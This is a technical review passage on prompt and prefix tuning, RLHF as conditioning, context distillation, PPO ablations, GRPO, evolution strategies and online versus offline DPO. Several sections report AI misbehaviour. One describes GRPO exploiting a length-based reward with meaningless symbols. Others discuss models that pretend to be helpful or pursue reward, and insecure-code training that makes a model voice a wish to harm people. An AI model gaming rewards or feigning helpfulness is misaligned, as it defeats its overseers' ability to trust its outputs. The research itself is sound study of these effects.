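Prefixes did much better at selecting among skills that a model already had. Petrov and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on four tasks (sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two) without indicating which task to perform, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A tuned prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model with the same pretraining, prefixes supplied at every layer produced a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But they reached only 1% on a task that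 required counting how often each digit appeared. This matches Genewein and colleagues' second limit, since counting was neither one of the pretraining tasks nor a combination of them.

The algebra is exact for one attention layer with fixed inputs. In the next layer the inputs have already changed, so the attention pattern can change too, though in fewer ways than new weights would allow. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably changed attention patterns in large language models but still performed badly. It concludes that fixed attention is not the cause and points to a trade-off between the prefix and the input, in which a prefix that is short relative to the input gets little attention and has little effect. The sorting experiment is therefore good evidence that prefixes have limits, but it may not explain those limits in large models.

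Even so, the kind of prefix matters. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) ranked ordinary prompts below tuned input vectors, and those below vectors supplied at every layer. Petrov and colleagues prove that, for a specially built transformer, one tuned input vector can specify any mapping from single-token inputs to single-token outputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^V$ such mappings, and a one-token prompt can select at most $V$ of them. The gap is smaller in practice, because pretrained weights are not built to read a lookup table from a prompt. LLaMA-7B gave 24,426 different completions when prompted with each of its 32,000 tokens, and a partial search over a single tuned vector found 46,812. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a fixed one-layer transformer, under mild assumptions, there are small datasets that no sequence of tuned input vectors can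 make it reproduce.

A counting argument limits what a text prompt can specify. If $N$ different questions each have a one-token answer from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^N$ possible sets of answers but fewer than $V^N$ prompts shorter than $N$ tokens. Some sets of answers therefore need a prompt of at least $N$ tokens, however capable the model is. This limit matters for arbitrary facts, such as a list of telephone numbers, but less for a rule like "be polite", which determines answers to millions of questions in two words.

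Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that a good prompt may exist but be hard to find. Deciding whether any prompt of limited length brings a given transformer's loss below a given level is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. The proof uses transformers built to encode hard logic puzzles, so it does not show that prompts for ordinary models are hard to find. Yu and colleagues also prove that prompts much shorter than the task rarely help, and that much longer ones will probably make a model give the same answer to all questions with the same length and last token. They recommend keeping a prompt's length roughly proportional to the length of the answers.

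### Feedback training as conditioning

In the Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training, the target is the reference model conditioned on evidence that a response is good. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build on this in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where they treat a pretrained language model more broadly as a predictor of what text the world would produce. A prompt conditions the model on the fact that a particular text appeared. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with more text than fits in a prompt. Reinforcement learning can condition the model indirectly, for example on the fact that some text meeting certain criteria appeared, without anyone having to write that text.

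Hubinger and colleagues use the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" for the idea that a model trained on feedback still predicts text, only under a new condition. The alternative is that training produces an agent that pursues high reward. They consider the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and give two reasons for doubt. First, a pretrained model must be able to predict people who plan and pursue goals, and training might lead it to choose its own outputs using the same mechanism. Second, training has to store the condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. If the condition is complicated, an agent with a simple goal that works out what earns reward might be easier to store.

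They suggest that a KL penalty would make the hypothesis more likely to hold if the theory carries over to practice. But the target formula specifies only the probabilities of responses, not how a network computes them. Two networks could produce identical probabilities for every training prompt, one by predicting text and the other by pursuing reward, and then behave differently on new prompts.

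Even if training imposes a condition, the reward may not determine which one. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". To make the condition clearer, Hubinger and colleagues recommend asking people for the probability that a response has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward, which is the form for which the Bayesian reading is exact.

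*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more recent version of this view and evidence for it. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* describes the result as a distribution over possible assistants, which the conversation then narrows. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would write its response.

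This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, since a character who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. It would also explain why the effect disappears when the training prompts are changed to ask for insecure code, since the same responses are then no longer evidence of malice. In another case, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

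These results are hard to explain if training only strengthens particular responses. However, they come from training on fixed text, so they are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, where the model's own samples and a reward determine the updates. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

The equivalence breaks down when a model interacts with something outside it, such as a search engine or a person. The best policy is then no longer simply the right distribution over outputs, as a comment on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a forum version of Korbak and colleagues' argument, points out. In the earlier example, continuations of one opening word scored 2 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, while continuations of the other all scored 0.4. At $\beta = 1$ the target favoured the first word because the policy could go on to make the good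 continuations more likely.

Now suppose the two words are search queries, and the search engine determines whether the result is good. Conditioning on a good outcome still favours the first query, by 1.64 to 1.49, because it in effect assumes good luck with the search engine. But the policy cannot influence the search engine, so the best policy under the KL-penalised objective weights each query by the exponential of its average reward, which is 1.22 for the first and 1.49 for the second. For models that use tools over many steps, KL-penalised training therefore still has a target, but it is not the reference model conditioned on success.

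### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the prompt $s$ and the user's input, while the student receives only the input. Training reduces the divergence between their next-token probabilities on responses that the teacher generates in the older form and the student generates in the on-policy form. As formulated in *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026), the two losses have no other difference.

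*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the on-policy form, with reverse KL, to optimised system prompts and to lessons a model drew from its own earlier solutions. On mathematics, text-based games and specialist tasks, the method was more accurate than the baselines and preserved more of the model's ability on unrelated tasks.

This form is equivalent to KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the log-ratio reward described earlier, which can make almost any chosen distribution the target. Here the chosen distribution is the prompted model:

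$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reward is high for responses that the prompt makes more likely. No person, reward model or verifier has to score anything, because all the feedback comes from the prompt.

The teacher's prompt can be a soft prompt, which is made of learned vectors instead of words. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tunes a separate soft prompt for each of several tasks, trains one student to match all the resulting teachers, and then discards the soft prompts.

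Training a model with the prompt present does not have the same effect. *P^2O* (2026) adds helpful templates to hard problems during reinforcement learning so that the model sometimes solves them. If the update raises the probability of a good solution given both the problem and the template, the model may come to depend on the template. The method therefore generates solutions with the template but raises the probability of good ones given the problem alone.

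*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good* describes a related method, which trains a model to predict text that begins with a human rating and then prompts it with a high rating. Training teaches the model how text varies with its rating, and the prompt sets the rating. The model therefore learns from human feedback by ordinary next-token prediction, with no policy gradient.

### Which is a special case of which

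Every prompted model is the exact target of KL-penalised fine-tuning with the log-ratio above as the reward. Some fine-tuning targets, however, cannot be produced by any prompt. For the coin predictor, a suitable reward would make the two-coin mixture the target, but no prefix produces that mixture.

Actual networks fit this theory less neatly. Petrov and colleagues describe fine-tuning as strictly more expressive than prompting, and their experiments show tasks that a network can learn through new weights but not through a prefix. But a prompt also gives the network extra material to attend to. A 50-page manual in the prompt is available word for word, whereas a fine-tuned model of the same size has to store the contents in its weights and may do so imperfectly. Prompting and fine-tuning are both special cases of choosing weights and a prefix together, with the weights fixed in prompting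 and the prefix empty in fine-tuning.

In theory, fine-tuning is therefore essential only when no prompt can elicit the desired behaviour from the pretrained model. Acting as an assistant may be a borderline case. Marks and colleagues note that a prompt containing fourteen example conversations was enough to turn a pretrained model into a rudimentary assistant, but labellers usually preferred InstructGPT to a carefully prompted GPT-3 of the same size.

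## Experiments that simplify or replace policy gradients

PPO's critic and clipping are not part of the objective that training maximises, so theory gives little indication of whether they help. In 2024 Ahmadian and colleagues tested them by removing components from PPO until little more than REINFORCE, a method from 1992, was left. Later experiments also removed the policy gradient.

### REINFORCE, leave-one-out and GRPO

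REINFORCE treats a whole response as one action and scales its update by $R(x,y) - b$, the reward (including the KL penalty) minus a baseline. The simplest baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. This average does not account for prompt difficulty, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt may count as good and a fine answer to a hard prompt as bad. PPO's critic avoids this problem but requires a second large network.

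The leave-one-out method (RLOO) gets the same information from extra samples. It draws $k$ responses to one prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The baseline for the first response is the average of the other three rewards, which is 1, so its advantage is 2. The baseline for the last response is 2, so its advantage is −2.

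| Reward | REINFORCE without a baseline | Leave-one-out | GRPO | Fine-tuning on the best sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.67 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.34 | 0 |

GRPO follows the same idea. It subtracts the average of the whole group, including the response's own reward, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

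$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_k)}$$

The subtraction is almost the same as in leave-one-out, because a leave-one-out advantage is always $k/(k-1)$ times the distance from the group's average, or 4/3 times with four responses. The division matters more. If the rewards were ten times smaller, at 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages would also be ten times smaller, but GRPO's would stay the same. This counteracts the slow training that Razin and colleagues traced to scores that lie too close together, but it also turns trivial differences between near-identical responses into full-sized updates. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping.

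### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues used two standard datasets, one of Reddit posts to summarise and one of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless reply. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) on both datasets and Llama (7 billion) on the conversations.

The first experiment tested the effect of the critic's bias by varying $\lambda$, the PPO parameter that controls how much advantage estimates rely on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage depends on the critic's prediction one token later. At $\lambda = 1$, it depends on the reward that the response actually earned, and the critic serves only as a baseline. Low values reduce noise but pass the critic's errors on to the policy. Of the four values tested (0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1), the highest gave the most reward, and reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ fell. The critic's errors therefore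 did more harm in these experiments than the noise it was meant to remove.

Next they turned off clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch because the policy changed slowly between updates. Reward did not fall without it and, if anything, rose slightly. They also removed the probability ratio.

Finally they gave up treating each token as a separate action. Besides the lack of intermediate rewards, they pointed out that adding a token changes the text in a perfectly predictable way, and argued that nothing is gained by estimating the value of half a response. GPT-4 judged the results by comparing each model's outputs with reference texts from the datasets:

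| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient per token, critic as baseline, no clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 samples | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |

"Back to Basics" reports that the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, although the win rates in its table make the smallest lead 2.8. The largest lead is on dialogue with Llama, where the PPO-trained model's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for leave-one-out. Answers that short would probably lose most comparisons, so much of the gap may come from a poor PPO run rather than from PPO itself. With Pythia, the plain policy gradient also beat PPO, but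 by less. The study used GPT-4 as its judge and didn't examine overoptimisation, so its results don't show whether the simpler methods exploit a reward model's mistakes more or less than PPO does.

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), in the last row of the table, has no policy gradient in the usual sense. It draws several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward, trains the model to predict it as if it were a human demonstration, and repeats with fresh samples. It never directly lowers the probability of a bad response. RAFT still beat PPO in every column and came within 5 points of leave-one-out.

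RAFT's weakness is that it depends on correctly identifying the best response. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT lost much more reward than leave-one-out did at the higher noise levels. Noise can easily change which of four responses ranks first, and RAFT trains only on that one, while leave-one-out also learns from the other three. RAFT also uses samples less efficiently. With Pythia, leave-one-out with two samples per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four. Negative updates therefore look useful for efficiency and robustness, but a model can improve a good deal without them.

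### Seventeen algorithms compared

PPO may do poorly in one laboratory's experiments because it was badly tuned, so a broader comparison is useful. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs at Google. They gave each algorithm a fixed compute budget and tried three values for each of three settings. All runs started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were the same two as in Ahmadian and colleagues' study, each with a learned reward model, plus a version of the summary task in which a fixed rule scored overlap with a reference summary and penalised length.

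The top group consisted of REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO, DPO, a variant of DPO called IPO, and best-of-n cloning, which trains the model to imitate the best of several samples. It did not include PPO. DPO used preferences collected during training here, so its result is not evidence about training on fixed data. Some algorithms earned high rewards by repeatedly producing the same output, which was not visible from the reward curves alone.

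The study identifies a group of good algorithms more reliably than it ranks the algorithms within that group. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, was right about 70% of the time. If it errs equally often in both directions, a true difference of 10 points in win rate shrinks to 4, and with 200 prompts the sampling error on each win rate is about 3.5 points. Two thirds of the best settings listed also used the lowest learning rate in the sweep, so some algorithms might have done better with an even lower one. Even so, both studies found no visible benefit from PPO's extra components on preference data, at least for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters.

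### Choices that raise the ceiling and choices that save time

Short experiments can mislead if one method learns faster and another ends up higher. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on separating the two. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with a verifier, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems. To each run they fitted the curve

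$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the model has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it climbs. With $B = 2$, a run reaches 90% of the gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, while with $B = 1$ it reaches only 75%.

Their starting point resembled GRPO without a KL penalty. It had no critic, and none of the changes they tested restored one. They varied one choice at a time, testing larger batches, longer responses and a larger model on their final recipe and the other choices on earlier versions of it:

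| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Form of the loss | Much higher ceiling with either of two alternatives to PPO-style clipping |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Larger batches, longer responses | Slower at first, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | Higher ceiling; beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its training compute |
| Letting generation and training overlap | Faster, similar ceiling |
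| Dividing advantages by a standard deviation per prompt, per batch or not at all | Similar results |

The row on standard deviations means that the division in GRPO, its main departure from leave-one-out, made little difference here.

Arithmetic has the most surprising effect. Separate programs generate the responses and compute the updates, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. These mismatches cause errors in the ratio $\rho$ between new and old probabilities. Fixing them raised the performance ceiling by 9 points, which is as large as many reported differences between algorithms, so differences in implementation can easily distort a comparison between two methods.

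Khatri and colleagues preferred CISPO, a loss close to REINFORCE. It caps the importance ratio and uses it as a fixed weight on the REINFORCE term, so every token contributes to the gradient, including those that PPO's clipping would drop. This preference is consistent with Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that clipping hardly matters, because their samples came from almost the current policy. Khatri and colleagues let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the model that generated the responses. Some correction for old samples is then necessary, and its form can matter.

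Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a final recipe, then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each run. Most versions now reached nearly the same ceiling. Returning to a clipped loss mainly lowered the steepness $B$, from 2.01 to 1.77, which would mean about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the gain if the midpoint were the same. The more precise arithmetic also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. So whether a choice is essential can depend on the rest of the recipe, since one that raises the ceiling of a fragile recipe may do little for a robust one.

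The ceilings are also estimates from a fitted curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after most runs with limited compute have ended. Over the range it examined, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted about as well as the curve, and such a line has no ceiling. Khatri and colleagues checked their predictions by extending runs to about twice the compute used for the fit, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the predictions held. This is stronger evidence that the curve forecasts well than that any estimated ceiling is exact.

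### Evolution strategies

All these methods compute how a change in each weight would alter the probability of the sampled tokens. Evolution strategies do without this calculation. They change the weights at random, see which changes raise the reward, and move in that direction. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each step works as follows:

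1. Make $N = 30$ copies of the model and add a different random vector $\sigma \varepsilon_n$ to the weights of each, where every entry of $\varepsilon_n$ comes from a standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is about 0.001.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most probable next token, and record its reward $R_n$.
3. Convert the rewards to $Z_n$ by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
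4. Move the original weights towards the noise in the better copies and away from the noise in the worse ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\, \varepsilon_n$$

If four copies earned 3, 2, 1 and 0, the values of $Z_n$ would be 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same numbers as in the GRPO column of the first table. However, GRPO compares responses from one model, while evolution compares models. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives evolution's objective as the average reward of the perturbed models, $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)]$. Its gradient is $\frac{1}{\sigma}\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[R(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$, which follows from the same identity as REINFORCE, with a distribution over weights instead of responses.

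Evolution strategies therefore remove only part of the recipe. They don't use backpropagation (calculating gradients through the network) or token probabilities, but they still use the reward, fresh responses from models close to the current one, and the comparison with a group average. Removing backpropagation saves a lot of memory in practice. The computer can save more by discarding the random vectors and regenerating them from their seeds.

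Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights, so few people expected 30 copies to be enough for a model with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run.

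| Countdown accuracy (%) | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

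The first row bears on whether reinforcement learning needs a starting policy that sometimes succeeds. The smallest model solved one puzzle in a thousand, so policy gradients had almost nothing to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that changing the weights directly can produce better models to continue the search from.

Other laboratories did not reproduce the size of evolution's lead. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' evolution code but used a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 53.0% with evolution and 56.4% with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had reported only 14.8% for GRPO. For the smallest Llama model, evolution reached 15.2%, close to the original result, but GRPO reached 37.6%. Across three mathematics benchmarks, the two methods were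 mostly within 3 or 4 points of each other. Cognizant, the laboratory that developed the method, describes evolution as competitive with PPO and GRPO on mathematics in a later update, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026). The safer reading is that the methods perform about equally well, which is still remarkable because evolution never computes a gradient through the network.

The number of copies needed may depend on how step 3 rescales rewards. With two copies, $Z_n$ is always +1 and −1, however small the gap between their rewards, so one lucky answer causes a full-sized step. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training with two copies and right-or-wrong rewards collapsed, and that turning off the rescaling was enough to fix this.

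Other work has made the search more efficient. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) replaces the random matrices with products of much smaller ones. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, added the leave-one-out baseline to that method, so that each random direction needs one evaluation instead of two. In fourteen comparisons with equal training time, on models with up to 14 billion parameters, the change produced eleven statistically significant gains and no significant losses. A good baseline evidently helps whether the random variation is in the responses or in the weights.

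### Reward hacking without a KL penalty

Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on the difference in length between the model's answer and a short correct one, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. A few meaningless symbols could therefore score as well as the right word.

GRPO exploited this loophole in some runs when the KL penalty weight was 0 or 0.01, but not at higher weights. Evolution never exploited the loophole, even though it had no KL penalty. It also stayed closer to the original model. At one setting it reached an average reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81 nats, while the best GRPO setting reached 0.911 with 1.59 nats.

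The proposed explanation is that evolution maximises the average reward across many slightly perturbed copies of a model. If a trick works only with precisely tuned weights, most of the copies fail at it and the average stays low. But many exploits don't require precise weights. A model that flatters its users would probably still do so after a small change to its weights, so the average would be high too. The experiment was also small, with four runs per setting on one simple task. It shows that the need for a KL penalty can depend on the optimiser, but it does not show that evolution is safe with a flawed reward model.

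### Large changes to the weights, and forgetting

A small divergence on the training task can hide large changes elsewhere. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method, without a KL penalty, on four tasks:

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | GRPO | Evolution, 100 steps | Evolution, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
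| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

Evolution and GRPO reach similar accuracies but produce different models. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence, evolution moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did. About 88% of the weights hardly changed under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under evolution.

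Their explanation is that most of the movement is a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights have no effect on the task. In those directions the rewards say nothing about the noise, so each step adds a random displacement that later steps do not correct. With $d$ weights and $T$ steps, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\, T\, d}{N}$$

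For $\alpha = 0.00075$, 100 steps, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of 86.6, and Hoy and colleagues measured 87.3 after the first task. After four tasks, the formula gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) estimates that evolution moves the weights about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit of useful movement.

Directions that are irrelevant to one task may matter to another. On average, training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with evolution and 0.01 with GRPO. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points with evolution and risen by 0.8 with GRPO. But scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, had risen by 2.2 points with evolution and fallen by 1.3 with GRPO. Drift varied widely between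 runs. Forgetting was clearer in a single run with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, whose Countdown accuracy fell from 37% to 20% as evolution went on to the other tasks, while with GRPO it rose from 38% to 40%.

Abdi and colleagues had found the same problem earlier. As their model learned Countdown through evolution, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, dropped by about 10%. The model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 steps, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling. A random walk would produce this pattern, since the drift continues after the learning has stopped. The formula also suggests that stopping early would reduce the drift and that using four times as many copies would halve the distance.

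However, evolution strategies do not always cause forgetting. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that they moved the weights much further than GRPO did, but the resulting models generally kept their performance on held-out tests and did better on them than the GRPO models. How far the weights move is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

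### Evolution on preference data

Most of the evolution experiments use tasks with verifiers, such as puzzles, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) also tested learned reward models. Its method first uses supervised fine-tuning to train a low-rank correction to the model's weights. Evolution then adjusts only the strengths of the directions in that correction, about 1,800 numbers for a 7-billion-parameter model.

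They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the helpful-and-harmless conversations and compared it with a model trained by GRPO on a low-rank correction. The evolution model scored higher on the reward model used in training. GPT-4o, an independent judge, preferred each model's answer 12% of the time and called the other 76% ties. The two models were equal by this measure, but so many ties could also mean that neither method had changed the model much. On HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, a learned reward model scored both methods above the fine-tuned model. Evolution moved the weights less than GRPO did there, the opposite of what Hoy and colleagues found. The likely reason is that drift grows with the number of weights searched, according to the random-walk formula, and this search covered only a couple of thousand.

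Evolution had mixed results on tests scored by fixed rules. On IFEval, it scored 55.5%, about level with PPO at 55.9% and ahead of low-rank GRPO at 48.3%, but full GRPO, which trains all the weights, reached 69.2%. On grade-school mathematics, evolution matched full GRPO at about 87%. Even random search over the same few parameters reached 84%, more than low-rank GRPO's 82%, so that benchmark may be too easy to show which optimiser is best.

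Evolution can also require many more scored responses. The IFEval run used 1.76 million, against about 123,000 for GRPO. The extra scoring hardly matters when a short program does it. On 128 GPUs, evolution reached a fixed accuracy in mathematics 7.8 times as fast as low-rank GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues acknowledge that a compute-heavy reward model could reduce or eliminate that advantage.

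## Experiments that drop the reward model or the model's own samples

Unlike PPO, DPO uses no separate reward model and no fresh responses from the policy. It also has no critic or clipping, but the experiments above suggest that these do little for language models. When PPO produces a better model than DPO, the cause could therefore be the reward model, the fresh responses, or both.

| | Labels directly from people | Labels from a reward model |
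|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | DPO | DPO on responses that a reward model has ranked |
| Responses from the current policy | People keep labelling throughout training | PPO, GRPO, online DPO |

Online DPO allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same loss as offline DPO. It draws several responses from the current policy, uses a reward model or another judge to pick a better and a worse one, and applies the DPO loss to that pair. But if the online labels come from a reward model and the offline labels come from people, the two versions still differ in both where the responses come from and who labels them.

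### How much the algorithm matters next to the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured what each part of training from feedback contributes. They started from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations, and scored every version on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Training after demonstrations | Average score |
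|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst of 14 preference datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best of the 14 | 61.0 |
| PPO on the best dataset, 13-billion-parameter reward model | 62.2 |
| The same with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |
| The same with more mathematics and coding prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of dataset changed the average score by 9.5 points. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets where the researchers tried both, but by only 0.7 points on average. Its largest gain over DPO was in coding (2.9 points), and it scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. It also scored 2.3 points higher in safety, but nearly all of that gain came from one dataset, votes collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

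A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the gain over the untrained policy was 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller one. With PPO, the larger model's advantage was only 0.6 points, mostly from a rise in grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%.

A reward model has the practical advantage that it can score responses to unlabelled prompts, which DPO can't use until someone supplies comparisons for them. PPO reached 62% on the mathematics benchmark, up from 46% before preference training, when it used prompts from the benchmark's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

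### The same loss on old and new samples

These results put a size on the difference between PPO and DPO but don't explain it. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, looked for the cause by using one loss for both kinds of training. They chose IPO, a relative of DPO, which minimises

$$\big(q_w - q_l - c\big)^2$$

Here $q_w$ and $q_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, which are DPO's scores $h_\theta$ without the factor $\beta$. The constant $c$ is a target for the gap between them, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap.

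An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges. It relabelled four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The researchers trained the offline policies, which had 770 million parameters, directly on these labels. For the online policies, they first used the same labels to train a small preference model, which then picked the winner of each new pair of responses. They plotted each policy's win rate, as judged by the large preference model, against its KL divergence from the starting model.

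Both kinds of training showed overoptimisation: win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training generally did better at the same divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though its lead was smaller for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. Tuning can't explain the lead, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training. They then tested five other possible explanations.

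| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The fixed responses are of poor quality | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Offline policies are less accurate judges | Compare accuracy on the labelled pairs with win rate | Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its win rate |
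| Losses that contrast two responses work badly offline | Train only to imitate the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

The most informative test shuffles the saved pairs. In their original order, training on them reproduces the online run, since every update is the same. Shuffling keeps the same responses and the same labels from the preference model, but the policy may now train early on responses that the online run generated thousands of steps later. On most datasets, this removed the advantage of online training, so the variety of the responses and the preference model's labels can't fully explain that advantage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the samples can be slightly out of date.

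But the loss also matters. When the policy only imitated winners, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. Timing seems to matter more when the loss also lowers the probability of some responses, perhaps because doing so achieves little if the policy would never write them.

The accuracy results are surprising because the offline loss trains the policy as a classifier. Offline policies identified the preferred response in 60% to 70% of the labelled pairs and online policies in slightly less than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. An online policy learns to rank the responses it currently produces, which keep changing. Offline training also lowered the probability of the dataset's winning responses more than online training did. The loss allows this as long as the probability of the losing responses falls further, and the probability removed from both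 goes to responses outside the dataset.

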